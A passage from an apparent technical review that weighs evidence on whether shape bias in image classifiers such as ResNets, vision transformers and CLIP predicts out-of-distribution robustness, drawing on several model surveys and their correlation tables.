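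The rank correlation across these ten models is 0.22, but it would be 0.79 without AlexNet and the adversarially trained network. The ten are also a haphazard selection, and CLIP's shape bias is uncertain. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports a shape bias of about 60% for a larger CLIP transformer. With that value, the correlation across all ten would fall to 0.13. These correlations probably overstate how well shape bias predicts OOD accuracy, because the OOD average includes cue-conflict images, for which the shape category counts as the correct answer.

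The three ResNet-50s without SimCLR training are more informative, because they share an architecture. The SWSL version's shape bias is only 6.5 points higher than the standard network's, but its OOD accuracy is 11.8 points higher. The adversarially trained version's shape bias is 47.4 points higher than the standard network's, but its OOD accuracy is 5.8 points lower. So OOD accuracy can improve substantially with little change in shape bias, and can fall even when shape bias rises sharply.

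### The counterexample from adversarial training

The adversarially trained network in the table is one of five ResNet-50s trained with limits of 0, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5 on the overall size of the perturbations, where 0 amounts to ordinary training. Shape bias rose with each increase in the limit. Geirhos and colleagues call this a perfect relationship and a big step toward human shape bias.

Yet they also found that stronger adversarial training made the networks more vulnerable to random image degradations. The most striking case was rotating the images by 90 degrees, which led to a 50% drop in accuracy. The most shape-biased network in the series therefore did not cope best, as it should have if more shape bias always brought more robustness.

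The averages over all 17 test sets changed less. In order of increasing budget, they were 54.5%, 55.1%, 54.7%, 53.0% and 50.1%, so mild adversarial training did not lower the average, and only the two largest budgets clearly did. Gains on the sets without ordinary textures may have offset losses on the distorted photographs. This would fit Gavrikov and Keuper's similar series, in which accuracy on ImageNet-R rose before it fell.

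The series is good evidence against the claim that every method of raising shape bias makes a model more robust. It is weaker evidence against the claim that shape bias itself helps, because other effects of adversarial training, such as lower clean accuracy, could outweigh that benefit.

Similarly, higher shape bias does not mean higher OOD accuracy among the three versions of ViT-22B, a later addition to *modelvshuman*, the public toolbox for these tests. ViT-22B is a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, trained on 4 billion images, and its versions take images 224, 384 and 560 pixels wide. The 224-pixel version has the highest OOD accuracy of any listed model, 83.7%, and a shape bias of 78.0% according to HyperAI. The 384-pixel version has a higher shape bias, 86.4%, but a lower OOD accuracy, 79.8%. The 560-pixel version has a shape bias of 83.8% and is not among the ten most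 accurate models, so its OOD accuracy is 68.2% or below.

All three are far more shape-biased than a standard CNN, and at least two are far more accurate on OOD images, so the broad trend across models remains. It doesn't hold among versions of one model.

### Transformers, CNNs and the size of the patches

Transformers tended to be both more shape-biased and more robust than CNNs. In *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explicitly attributed the robustness to the shape bias. They compared five DeiT-type vision transformers, with between 5 and 307 million parameters, against two CNNs based on ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet without external data. On cue-conflict images, most of the transformers classified by shape more often and by texture less often than the CNNs, and this tendency was stronger in larger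 transformers. Most transformers also did better on corrupted and stylized images.

Part of that advantage came from the image augmentation used in training. The second CNN differed from the first only in using the same augmentation as the transformers, and it was about 4 points more accurate on ImageNet-C, though most transformers still beat it.

The study's most useful comparison is between two transformers of equal size, one with 16×16-pixel patches and the other with 32×32-pixel patches. The model with larger patches classified more cue-conflict images by shape. It also did better on Stylized-ImageNet, despite its lower accuracy on clean images. It was less accurate on ImageNet-C, and both models lost about the same amount of accuracy from clean to corrupted images. The extra shape bias therefore came with a benefit only on images whose texture had been replaced, where some benefit would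 be expected.

ImageNet-R is a partial exception to that expectation. Most of the transformers scored higher than the CNNs on its paintings and other renditions, but both kinds of model lost a similar amount of accuracy relative to clean images of the same 200 classes. Zhang and colleagues concluded that transformers have no particular advantage in generalizing from photographs to art. The transformers' higher accuracy on ImageNet-R seems to come largely from being better classifiers in general.

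Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, found the same effect of patch size in a different set of models. They took vision transformers and ResNets pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images and fine-tuned them all on ImageNet. They reported shape accuracy, the share of all cue-conflict images that a model assigns to the shape class, rather than shape bias. Transformers with 32-pixel patches had higher shape accuracy than those with 16-pixel patches. But on clean images, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, smaller patches improved performance when there was enough training data. A survey that included many transformers with different patch sizes could therefore find a negative relation between shape accuracy and OOD accuracy.

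Which architecture was more robust also depended on the training data. The transformers were less robust than ResNets of similar size after training on ImageNet alone, but generally more robust after training on 300 million images. Zhang and colleagues, however, found transformers more robust even with ImageNet alone. The DeiT training recipe, designed to make transformers work with less data, probably explains much of this disagreement.

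The gap in shape bias between transformers and CNNs varies with the models compared. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) describes large transformers as less texture-biased than CNNs. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) reports more shape bias in a supervised transformer than in ConvNeXt, a more modern CNN, but only a marginal gap between the CLIP versions of these two architectures. The gap between CLIP models is large when the CNN is an older one. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* reports a shape bias of about 20% for CLIP with a ResNet-50 and 60% for CLIP with a large transformer.

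Larger CLIP transformers don't necessarily have a higher shape bias either. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) compares two with the same training data and finds a shape bias of 0.54 for the larger and 0.63 for the smaller. The smaller one uses 32-pixel patches and the larger one 14-pixel patches, so patch size may contribute to the difference here too.

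A higher shape bias also doesn't make a model more human-like in every respect. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021), a transformer had more shape bias than a ResNet, but the ResNet's overall distribution of errors was closer to that of people. Both can be true because shape bias is calculated only from answers that match an image's shape or texture, and most errors match neither.

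### A survey of 624 models without OOD accuracy

*Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) measured 624 ImageNet models, twelve times as many as Geirhos and colleagues. The models' shape biases ranged from about 10% to 60% and their clean accuracies from about 60% to 90%. The correlation between the two was 0.45. All correlations in the study are Pearson correlations, which use values rather than ranks. Most models with a shape bias above 40% had a clean accuracy above 80%.

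Shape bias depends only on a model's final answers. Oliveira and colleagues also examined how much information about shape a model holds in its penultimate layer, the last one before the classification. They used 21,845 images, made by repainting photographs of objects from 20 classes, each in five different textures. They then paired images that had the same shape but different textures, and images that had the same texture but different shapes.

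For each neuron in the layer, they calculated how strongly its activations for the two images correlate across many pairs. If the activations are similar whenever the shape is the same, the neuron responds to shape. Averaging over all neurons gives one correlation for shape, ρₛ, and one for texture, ρₜ. A third factor, called residual, stands for everything else and has a correlation of 1 by definition. The researchers then convert these values into shares of the layer:

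**shape share = exp(ρₛ) / [exp(ρₛ) + exp(ρₜ) + exp(1)]**

The texture share has exp(ρₜ) in the numerator instead. The internal shape measure is the shape share divided by the sum of the shape and texture shares. For example, if ρₛ = 0.2 and ρₜ = 0.3, the shape share is 23.1%, the texture share is 25.5% and the internal measure is 47.5%.

The method doesn't sort individual neurons into types, although Oliveira and colleagues describe the shares as numbers of shape neurons and texture neurons. The residual cancels out of the final ratio, which depends only on the difference between ρₛ and ρₜ. The models' ratios range from about 35% to 55%, which corresponds to differences between roughly −0.6 and +0.2.

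The internal measure had a correlation of 0.57 with clean accuracy and 0.66 with ordinary shape bias. The second correlation is reassuring because the two measures use different images and different parts of the model, but more than half of the variation in one measure is still unexplained by the other. The shape and texture shares had a correlation of −0.91, which the researchers interpret as a trade-off between the two kinds of knowledge. Some of this negative correlation comes from the formula, since the three shares must add up to 100%.

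The correlation between shape bias and clean accuracy varied a great deal between families of related architectures. It was 0.78 in the ResNeXt family of CNNs but 0.22, and not significant, among the ViT models. The ViT sample was too small to rule out a correlation as high as the overall value of 0.45. The reported p-value of about 0.22 implies about 33 models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.13 to 0.52.

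Oliveira and colleagues conclude that training for accuracy naturally leads to more shape bias, and that special methods for raising it may be unnecessary. Their best example is a Noisy Student network, which had both the highest clean accuracy in the collection and a shape bias above 60%. They describe it as trained solely for ImageNet performance, but it also learned from 300 million extra images. Differences in training data could therefore account for part of the correlation. The tiny p-values (below 10⁻³¹ for the correlation of 0.45) don't rule this out, and they were calculated as if 89 ResNets and 42 versions of a transformer called XCiT were each independent evidence.

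Oliveira and colleagues did not measure OOD accuracy, so their 624 models provide no evidence on whether shape bias predicts robustness. They say the effect of shape bias on OOD generalization remains unclear and leave it for future work. They found, however, that shape bias and clean accuracy tend to rise together in a large mixed collection, so studies of such collections need to control for clean accuracy.

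### What a mixed collection can settle

A survey of different architectures can show whether shape bias helps in choosing among the models people use. It can also refute a general rule, as the results for adversarially trained networks did. It is much harder to explain a correlation with such a survey.

CLIP has high shape bias and high OOD accuracy, but it also differs from a standard ResNet-50 in its architecture, training images and use of text, so it is hard to tell whether shape bias explains its accuracy. To separate some of these factors, Geirhos and colleagues relabeled ImageNet with CLIP's predictions and trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on the new labels, which did not improve robustness. A version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 in place of the transformer also had poor OOD accuracy. So neither better labels nor CLIP's training method can explain its robustness alone, and the researchers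 suggest that the method and the architecture work together. Even partly separating the factors for this one model took extra experiments, and a correlation across 52 or 624 models includes many models that differ in several ways at once.

Many correlations from earlier work disappeared when Gavrikov and Keuper held the architecture fixed. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) examines differences in architecture separately from differences in training. But fixing the architecture doesn't remove the influence of training data, which was the strongest factor in the 2021 regression. A later survey of 326 models makes it possible to examine that influence.

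## The survey of 326 models and the effect of training data

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2026) measured both shape bias and OOD accuracy in 326 publicly available models, from AlexNet to vision-language models released in 2025. Their study, *Beyond Accuracy: What Matters in Designing Well-Behaved Image Classification Models?*, found a rank correlation of 0.62 between shape bias and relative robustness, which is strong for such a large and varied collection. But some models were trained on 1.3 million photographs and others on billions of web images, so the training data could account for part of the correlation.

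### What the survey measured

The survey scores every model on nine measures: clean accuracy, three kinds of robustness, calibration error (the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy), class balance (how evenly accuracy and confidence are spread across classes), object focus (reliance on the object instead of the background), shape bias and number of parameters. The researchers used most models as published but trained a few further so that they could classify ImageNet images.

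All three robustness scores are forms of relative robustness, because each divides by clean accuracy. Adversarial robustness uses accuracy under two standard attacks, and corruption robustness uses accuracy on ImageNet-C. What Hesse and colleagues call OOD robustness combines five other test sets: ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, Stylized-ImageNet, edge images and silhouettes. If A₁ to A₅ are a model's accuracies on these sets, then

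**OOD robustness = (A₁ · A₂ · A₃ · A₄ · A₅)^(1/5) / clean accuracy**

The numerator is a geometric mean, which the researchers chose so that a set with generally high accuracies would not dominate the others.

The first two columns below give the published rank correlations. The last column gives the partial correlations calculated from them to remove the effect of clean accuracy.

| Measure | Correlation with shape bias | Correlation with clean accuracy | Partial correlation with shape bias |
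|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.26 | | |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| OOD robustness | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.58 |

Clean accuracy explains most of the weak link with adversarial robustness but very little of the other two links. Model size also explains little of the link between shape bias and OOD robustness. The number of parameters correlates with both shape bias (0.53) and OOD robustness (0.43), but holding it fixed instead of clean accuracy lowers the correlation between the two only from 0.62 to 0.51.

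In the survey, corruption robustness (correlation 0.80) and class balance (0.76) both predict OOD robustness better than shape bias does (0.62). The class balance correlation is weak evidence that treating classes evenly helps a model recognize sketches. Vision-language models score far above the rest on both class balance and OOD robustness, and one exceptional group can produce a strong correlation across a whole collection. These models also have unusually high shape bias, so the same caution applies to the shape bias correlation.

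Hesse and colleagues write that increasing shape bias improves accuracy, adversarial robustness and OOD robustness. Correlations across trained models can't show that shape bias causes these improvements. One of their own comparisons also contradicts the claim about accuracy, since adversarial training raised average shape bias from 0.29 to 0.72 while clean accuracy fell from 82% to 74%.

### How the OOD score favors a positive link

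All five test sets mostly lack the objects' usual textures, and three of them (stylized images, edge images and silhouettes) were designed that way. The score also includes no new photographs like those in ImageNet-V2 or ImageNet-A. Some positive correlation between the score and shape bias is therefore almost guaranteed. The correlation of 0.61 between shape bias and corruption robustness on ImageNet-C is more informative in this respect.

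Dividing OOD accuracy by clean accuracy also favors models that are shape-biased but less accurate. This can reverse a result, as it did for the five adversarially trained networks in the earlier worked example and does again here. Adversarial training raised average OOD robustness from 0.60 to 0.63, but OOD accuracy, calculated by multiplying each model's score by its clean accuracy, fell from about 50% to 47%.

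Dividing by clean accuracy can also produce scores above 1, because the two tasks differ in difficulty. In the survey's versions of the sketch, stylized, edge and silhouette sets, a model chooses among 16 broad categories, while clean accuracy requires a choice among 1,000 classes. One CLIP model classifies 63% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly and has an OOD robustness of 1.12. Because the task with photographs is much harder, this score doesn't mean that the model recognizes sketches and silhouettes better than photographs, and a score of 1.00 doesn't mean that changing the images has no effect on a model.

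The geometric mean has a different problem, because one very low accuracy can pull down the whole score. If a model keeps 70% of its accuracy on four sets and 1% on the fifth, the ordinary average is 0.56 but the geometric mean is 0.30. The edge and silhouette sets contain only 160 images each, so chance affects their results more than those of the larger sets.

Some individual scores are hard to explain by anything the survey measures. For example, two adversarially trained versions of ConvNeXt-L, a large modern CNN, have similar shape biases (0.73 and 0.74), clean accuracies (78% and 77%) and corruption robustness (0.65 and 0.66), but their OOD robustness is 0.86 and 0.49. If they did equally well on four of the five sets, their accuracies on the fifth would have to differ by a factor of about 17.

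### The link within narrower groups

Several correlations changed when Hesse and colleagues analyzed CNNs and transformers separately. Shape bias and clean accuracy are strongly correlated among CNNs but only weakly among transformers, similar to what Oliveira and colleagues found for ResNeXt and ViT models. Adversarial robustness is negatively correlated with both corruption robustness and OOD robustness among CNNs, but positively correlated with both among transformers.

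The researchers suspected that training data might cause some of these differences, because more of the transformers were trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million images. So they also separated the models by dataset. Among CNNs, the negative correlations with adversarial robustness appeared only in those trained on ordinary ImageNet (ImageNet-1k). Among transformers, the significant correlations were much the same with either dataset.

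The rank correlations below measure the link between shape bias and OOD robustness, including within such groups. They are calculated from the published scores of individual models, except for the correlation across the whole collection, which is the published value. The two ImageNet-1k groups include only models with standard supervised training, so they leave out adversarial training and some newer recipes.

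| Group | Models | Rank correlation of shape bias and OOD robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 326 | 0.62 |
| CNNs trained on ImageNet-1k | 69 | 0.54 |
| Transformers trained on ImageNet-1k | 66 | 0.42 |
| CNNs trained on ImageNet-21k | 16 | 0.30 |
| Transformers trained on ImageNet-21k | 19 | 0.17 |
| Vision-language models without fine-tuning on ImageNet | 25 | −0.02 |

The correlation is lower in every group than in the whole collection, so part of the 0.62 seems to come from differences between groups, such as the high averages of vision-language models on both measures. The correlation is still moderate among models trained on ImageNet-1k, which is the survey's best evidence that training data doesn't fully explain the relation. The three groups trained on more data have too few models to rule out a moderate positive correlation.

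Among the 69 CNNs, the three BagNets have the lowest shape biases, from 0.03 to 0.05, and can use only small patches of an image. Their OOD robustness is 0.25 to 0.31, which fits the idea that a network needs shape once texture is gone. But the BagNets also have low clean accuracy, between 46% and 65%, and are not typical CNNs.

A few models can change the correlation in a small group. Three of the 16 CNNs trained on ImageNet-21k are versions of EfficientNetV2 with OOD robustness between 0.13 and 0.16, far below all the others, although their corruption robustness is normal. Without these three, the correlation rises from 0.30 to 0.74.

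Among the 19 transformers trained on ImageNet-21k, shape bias has a rank correlation of 0.73 with corruption robustness but only 0.17 with OOD robustness. This is unexpected, because if shape bias helped mainly by replacing lost texture, it should correlate more strongly with OOD robustness than with corruption robustness. Model size may account for some of the 0.73 correlation. The smallest ViT in the group has 6 million parameters, a shape bias of 0.27 and a corruption robustness of 0.56, while one with 304 million parameters has a shape bias of 0.54 and a corruption robustness of 0.84.

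Among the 25 vision-language models, shape bias has a correlation of about 0.33 with OOD accuracy but no correlation with relative robustness, which is OOD accuracy divided by clean accuracy. With this few models, a correlation as far from zero as 0.33 would occur by chance about one time in ten.

### Corruption scores that conflict with other studies

Some of the scores behind the survey's correlation with corruption robustness conflict with other measurements. That correlation would otherwise be the survey's most convincing evidence for the 2019 claim. The clearest case involves three training recipes called A1, A2 and A3, which combine stronger image augmentation with newer optimizers and run for 600, 300 and 100 passes through the data. Hesse and colleagues tested 19 CNNs with each recipe. Corruption robustness averaged 0.06 for A1 and A2 and 0.04 for A3, compared with 0.50 for the same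 architectures with standard training. A score of 0.06 means that a model with 80% clean accuracy classifies about 5% of corrupted images correctly.

Gavrikov and Keuper's figures for the A1 version of ResNet-50 imply a corruption robustness of roughly 0.64, while the survey reports 0.05. The two studies' figures for the standard ResNet-50 are close, at 0.54 and 0.51, so a general difference in method can't easily explain the gap.

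The survey also conflicts with the 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues. In that study, a ResNet-50 trained on 940 million images was much more accurate than the standard version across 17 OOD test sets, most of which used distortions. In the survey, what appears to be the same network has a corruption robustness of only 0.08.

Hesse and colleagues suggest that the A recipes may encourage overfitting to the training images. Long training is unlikely to explain the low scores, since A3 has the shortest training of the three and the lowest score. Some networks with standard training also have very low scores. In the RegNet family of CNNs, the 4gf model scores 0.02, while the next smaller and larger models score 0.55 and 0.57. All three have clean accuracies of 79% or 80%. The cause of the low scores is unknown.

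This matters for the main result because 57 of the 326 models use one of the A recipes. Their average shape bias is between 0.17 and 0.27, depending on the recipe, compared with about 0.31 for the whole survey. Their average OOD robustness is also low, between 0.27 and 0.31. Models that score low on both strengthen a positive correlation, so if the robustness scores of these 57 models are wrong, the correlations of 0.61 and 0.62 are probably too high.

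The A recipes also affect the adversarial results. A1 models have low shape bias, but their average adversarial robustness is 0.47, almost as high as the 0.52 of adversarially trained models. Under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, the A1 models fall to 0.05, while the adversarially trained models score 0.68. The weak correlation between shape bias and adversarial robustness may therefore depend partly on the choice of attacks. However, Hesse and colleagues report that all their statistically significant conclusions about correlations stayed the same with AutoAttack.

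### What changes when training changes

The survey also compares groups of models with the same or similar architectures but different training. These comparisons remove many of the other differences between models in the collection, though they don't isolate shape bias. If shape bias largely determined OOD robustness, a training change that affected one should usually affect the other.

| Change | Models in each group | Shape bias | OOD robustness |
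|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 11 | 0.29 → 0.72 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
| Self-supervised pretraining, then fine-tuning of the whole network | 25 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.58 → 0.73 |
| Self-supervised pretraining, then training of the last layer only | 13 | 0.34 → 0.40 | 0.58 → 0.59 |
| ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k, transformers | 16 | 0.39 → 0.42 | 0.61 → 0.69 |
| ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k, CNNs | 14 | 0.29 → 0.33 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
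| Semi-supervised training (labeled and unlabeled images) | 13 | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.59 → 0.59 |
| Vision-language training | 24 | 0.35 → 0.56 | 0.56 → 1.00 |

Adversarial training more than doubled shape bias, but the small rise in OOD robustness was not statistically significant. Self-supervised pretraining with full fine-tuning raised OOD robustness by 0.15 and left shape bias almost unchanged. Only vision-language training produced a large increase in both.

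Shape bias rose by at least 0.37 in all 11 pairs in the adversarial average, but OOD robustness rose in six, fell in four and stayed the same in one. The standard ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 0.22 to 0.64, while its OOD robustness fell from 0.50 to 0.41. In one small transformer, shape bias rose from 0.34 to 0.72 and OOD robustness from 0.59 to 0.72. A large increase in shape bias is therefore a poor predictor of the change in OOD robustness, even on test sets without ordinary textures.

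The unchanged averages for CNNs trained on ImageNet-21k are misleading because they include the three unusual EfficientNetV2 models. The average OOD robustness of those three fell from 0.50 to 0.14, while their shape bias rose from 0.25 to 0.36. In the other 11 pairs, OOD robustness rose from 0.63 to 0.73 and shape bias rose only from 0.30 to 0.32. More data seems to have helped most of these CNNs about as much as it helped the transformers.

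The semi-supervised comparison contains a similar split. Its eight EfficientNets improved, but its five ResNets and ResNeXts got worse, and all five are among the models with unexplained corruption scores below 0.1.

The significance tests also need some caution, because the same standard model is often paired with several others. The ordinary ViT-B/16, for example, appears many times in the comparison with vision-language models, so its 24 entries aren't independent. The rise from 0.56 to 1.00 is too large for this to matter much, but smaller differences, such as the one in shape bias after self-supervised pretraining, deserve little weight.

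### Training data as a confounder

The eight EfficientNets, B0 to B7 in order of size, also have semi-supervised versions trained with the Noisy Student method, which uses 300 million additional images. OOD robustness was higher in all eight of these versions, with the average rising from 0.62 to 0.77. Shape bias was higher in six, and the average across all eight rose from 0.24 to 0.30.

Shape bias increased by very different amounts. For B7, it rose from 0.26 to 0.44, while OOD robustness rose from 0.57 to 0.86. For B1, it rose only from 0.24 to 0.25, although OOD robustness rose from 0.58 to 0.72. The extra images, or something else about the Noisy Student method, can evidently improve OOD robustness without changing shape bias much. In larger networks they tend to raise both, so training data can confound the relationship between them.

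But more data doesn't always raise shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper tested a ResNet-50 that was also trained on YFCC-100M, which contains 100 million images. It generally performed better than the standard ResNet-50 but had the same shape bias, 0.21. ViT-22B has a very large training set and a very high shape bias, but it also has about 900 times as many parameters as a ResNet-50, so its shape bias can't be attributed to data alone.

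The content of the training images matters as well as their number. A vision-language model such as CLIP learns to match web images with their accompanying text. It can then classify a picture by finding the class name that fits best, without training on labeled ImageNet photographs. Web images include drawings, cartoons and paintings, often with captions that name the object. A sketch of a cat is not really out of distribution for a model that has seen thousands of captioned cat sketches, so the model may recognize it whether or not it prefers shape to texture in a cue-conflict image.

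Hesse and colleagues accept that this is one reason vision-language models score highly, citing *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* by Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) as evidence, but they don't think it is the only reason. Of the 15 models in the survey with the highest OOD accuracy, not divided by clean accuracy, 14 are vision-language models. The best of these reaches 87%, compared with 79% for the best model without language training, a version of DINOv2 that also learned from a large dataset. They conclude that learning from language probably helps in some other way.

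The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images, while the vision-language models on the list were trained on at least 400 million, and many on more than a billion. The datasets may also contain different shares of drawings and other renditions. Separating the effect of language from that of data would require training both kinds of model on the same images.

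#### CLIP models with low shape bias, and after fine-tuning

One pair of networks in the survey suggests that web data can improve OOD robustness without increasing shape bias. CLIP with a ResNet-50 has a shape bias of 0.20, slightly below the standard ResNet-50's 0.22, but its OOD robustness is 1.00, twice the standard network's 0.50. Its OOD accuracy is also higher (about 60% compared with 38%), so dividing by clean accuracy doesn't by itself explain the difference in robustness. Its corruption robustness is lower (0.45 compared with 0.51), which may be why Geirhos and colleagues found that a CLIP ResNet-50 did poorly on their distorted images. This pair is weak evidence, because CLIP with a ResNet-101 has an OOD robustness of only 0.53.

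Fine-tuning provides evidence for a link, because the original training data stay the same. The survey includes two of OpenAI's CLIP transformers as released and after further training on ImageNet.

| CLIP model | Shape bias | Clean accuracy (%) | OOD robustness | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, as released | 0.58 | 63 | 1.12 | 71 |
| ViT-B/32, fine-tuned | 0.40 | 82 | 0.80 | 66 |
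| ViT-B/16, as released | 0.48 | 68 | 1.11 | 75 |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 0.34 | 85 | 0.82 | 70 |

In both models, fine-tuning lowered shape bias and OOD accuracy but raised clean accuracy. This could be because ImageNet training teaches a model to rely on texture, which makes it less robust. But fine-tuning on photographs could also have weakened what the models had learned about sketches and paintings, and lowered shape bias as a side effect.

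A vision-language model's shape bias can change with the prompt. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* tested chat-style models, which join an image encoder, often from CLIP, to a large language model. Most had a higher shape bias than a common CLIP encoder tested alone, which scored roughly 60%. Changing only the written instructions could lower shape bias to 49% or raise it to 72%, without significantly affecting accuracy on the cue-conflict images. In 11 direct comparisons, adding the language model raised or lowered shape bias by less than 10 points, so most of the preference for shape seems to come from the image encoder.

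#### One CLIP model during training

Following a single model through training avoids comparing models trained on different datasets. In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment* (2025), Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues tested saved versions of one CLIP transformer, from its random starting state to the 65th epoch of training. For each version, they measured texture bias on the cue-conflict images and accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. They also measured noise sensitivity, the share of CIFAR-100 accuracy the model lost when the images contained Gaussian noise.

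CLIP's texture bias and noise sensitivity both peaked early in training and then declined, and the two curves had a correlation of 0.62. The researchers suggest that CLIP first learns local patterns such as textures and later develops more abstract, shape-based representations that are less sensitive to noise.

Clean accuracy rose throughout training and was correlated with both texture bias (−0.74) and noise sensitivity (−0.44), so it could explain part of this correlation. Removing its linear effect lowers the correlation from 0.62 to about 0.48. Some association remains, but many other properties of a network also change steadily during training, and any two of them are likely to be correlated. The saved versions also come from a single training run, so they aren't independent evidence.

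The test of texture bias also differed from the standard one. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues had the model choose between only two descriptions, one naming the shape class and one naming the texture class. Their robustness test covered only one type of noise on small images. The study supports a link between texture bias and noise sensitivity within one model, but its evidence doesn't extend to sketches, renditions or new photographs.

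## Forty-eight models with one architecture

Gavrikov and Keuper removed two of the main confounders in earlier surveys, architecture and training data, by comparing 48 ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet. Any differences between the networks therefore come from the training method or from chance. They found that shape bias doesn't predict accuracy across all the kinds of test they used, and that it tends to be lower in networks with higher accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images (clean accuracy). But they compared raw accuracies without controlling for clean accuracy. Controlling for it, using their published figures, makes the correlations between shape bias and accuracy on corrupted images and renditions strongly positive.

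### How the study worked

Every architecture has inductive biases, or built-in tendencies to learn some solutions more readily than others, which could affect both shape bias and robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper excluded even ResNet-50s with a different activation function, because such small changes can greatly affect performance. They also excluded models trained on outside data, which might contain images like those in the test sets. ResNet-50 was also a practical choice because researchers have tried many training methods on it.

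The 48 networks fall into seven categories. The ranges of shape bias come from Gavrikov and Keuper's tables.

| Category | Networks | What is different about the training | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | The original ResNet-50 recipe | 0.21 |
| Adversarial training | 15 | Adversarial perturbations with various budgets | 0.21 to 0.72 |
| Augmentation | 12 | Images altered by noise, distortion, mixing or similar methods | 0.20 to 0.52 |
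| Contrastive learning | 6 | Learning without labels, then a final layer with labels | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Newer recipes | 10 | Updated combinations of training settings | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| Stylized images | 3 | The 2019 networks of Geirhos and colleagues | 0.20 to 0.81 |
| Frozen filters | 1 | Convolution filters with random weights | 0.31 |

Earlier comparisons often copied accuracies from the papers that introduced each model. Gavrikov and Keuper found that some researchers had prepared their test images inconsistently. For example, some had resized and cropped ImageNet-C images, which are already the right size, and so lost detail. The software that decompresses the image files can also change a result. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore ran every test themselves, on one system and with the same image preparation for all networks.

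They sorted the tests into four groups and averaged each network's accuracy within a group. The in-distribution group consists of the ImageNet validation set, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-ReaL, which is the validation set with corrected labels. The robustness group consists of ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-A. The concepts group consists of ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and a 16-class version of Stylized-ImageNet. The fourth group is an adversarial attack on the validation images, with a small perturbation budget because networks without adversarial training are so vulnerable to such attacks.

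Gavrikov and Keuper then calculated the rank correlation between shape bias and accuracy in each group and used permutation tests to assess significance. They did this for all 48 networks, for the 15 with adversarial training and for the other 33. Their published coefficients are below.

| Test group | All 48 | Adversarially trained (15) | Others (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | −0.76 | −0.98 | −0.60 |
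| Robustness | −0.53 | −0.91 | not significant |
| Concepts | not significant | not significant | 0.41 |
| Adversarial attack | 0.47 | not significant | not significant |

The original chart shows a 0 wherever a correlation is not significant, which readers could easily mistake for a measured value of zero. With 15 networks, a rank correlation must be stronger than about ±0.52 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate correlation.

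The correlation of 0.47 for adversarial attacks probably results from confounding. Adversarial training is designed to protect against such attacks, and it also raises shape bias, so pooling networks with and without it produces a positive correlation. Within each group, the correlation isn't significant.

### Shape bias and ordinary accuracy

The only consistent result in the table is that networks with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower shape bias. Oliveira and colleagues instead found a correlation of +0.45 between shape bias and clean accuracy across 624 models with different architectures. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* also reports a positive correlation across different architectures and a negative one across 32 ResNet-50s, at least with the standard cue-conflict test.

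Two categories of networks account for much of the negative relation between shape bias and clean accuracy. The ten newer recipes have clean accuracies between 77.6% and 80.3% and a shape bias of at most 0.21. Strong adversarial training raises shape bias to as much as 0.72 and lowers clean accuracy to as little as 54.5%. In the remaining 23 networks, the rank correlation is only about −0.28, which isn't significant.

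Gavrikov and Keuper ask whether a strongly shape-biased network can do very well on ImageNet without extra data. None of their networks does, but one trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix comes close to the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50. It has a shape bias of 0.52 and a clean accuracy of 75.8%, compared with 0.21 and 76.2% for the standard network. Shape bias can therefore increase substantially with little loss of clean accuracy.

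An older experiment also kept the training method fixed. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 15 copies of Inception, a type of CNN, that differed only in their random starting weights. They measured a preference for shape over color, rather than over texture, with a test adapted from research on children. Each network was given an object and two others, one that matched its shape and one that matched its color. The match whose internal representation was more similar to the first object's counted as the network's choice.

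On photographs from the child studies, the 15 networks chose the shape match 62.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. The correlation between this preference and classification accuracy was 0.15. On a second set of photographs, collected from the web, it was −0.06. Neither correlation was significant.

These results are only weak evidence that shape preference and accuracy are unrelated in general, because the 15 accuracies barely varied. Ritter and colleagues also didn't measure OOD accuracy. But their experiment shows that networks can differ in shape preference and still have almost identical clean accuracy. The strong relation among the 48 ResNet-50s is therefore more likely to come from the training methods than from a necessary conflict between using shape and being accurate.

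The experiment also suggests caution about small differences between networks. Random starting weights alone produced a standard deviation of 4.9 points, which would be large compared with the range of 0.13 to 0.21 among the newer recipes. However, the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Gavrikov and Keuper's collection also has one near-duplicate pair, the standard network and one trained with an adversarial budget of zero, and both have a shape bias of 0.21.

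### The curve among adversarially trained networks

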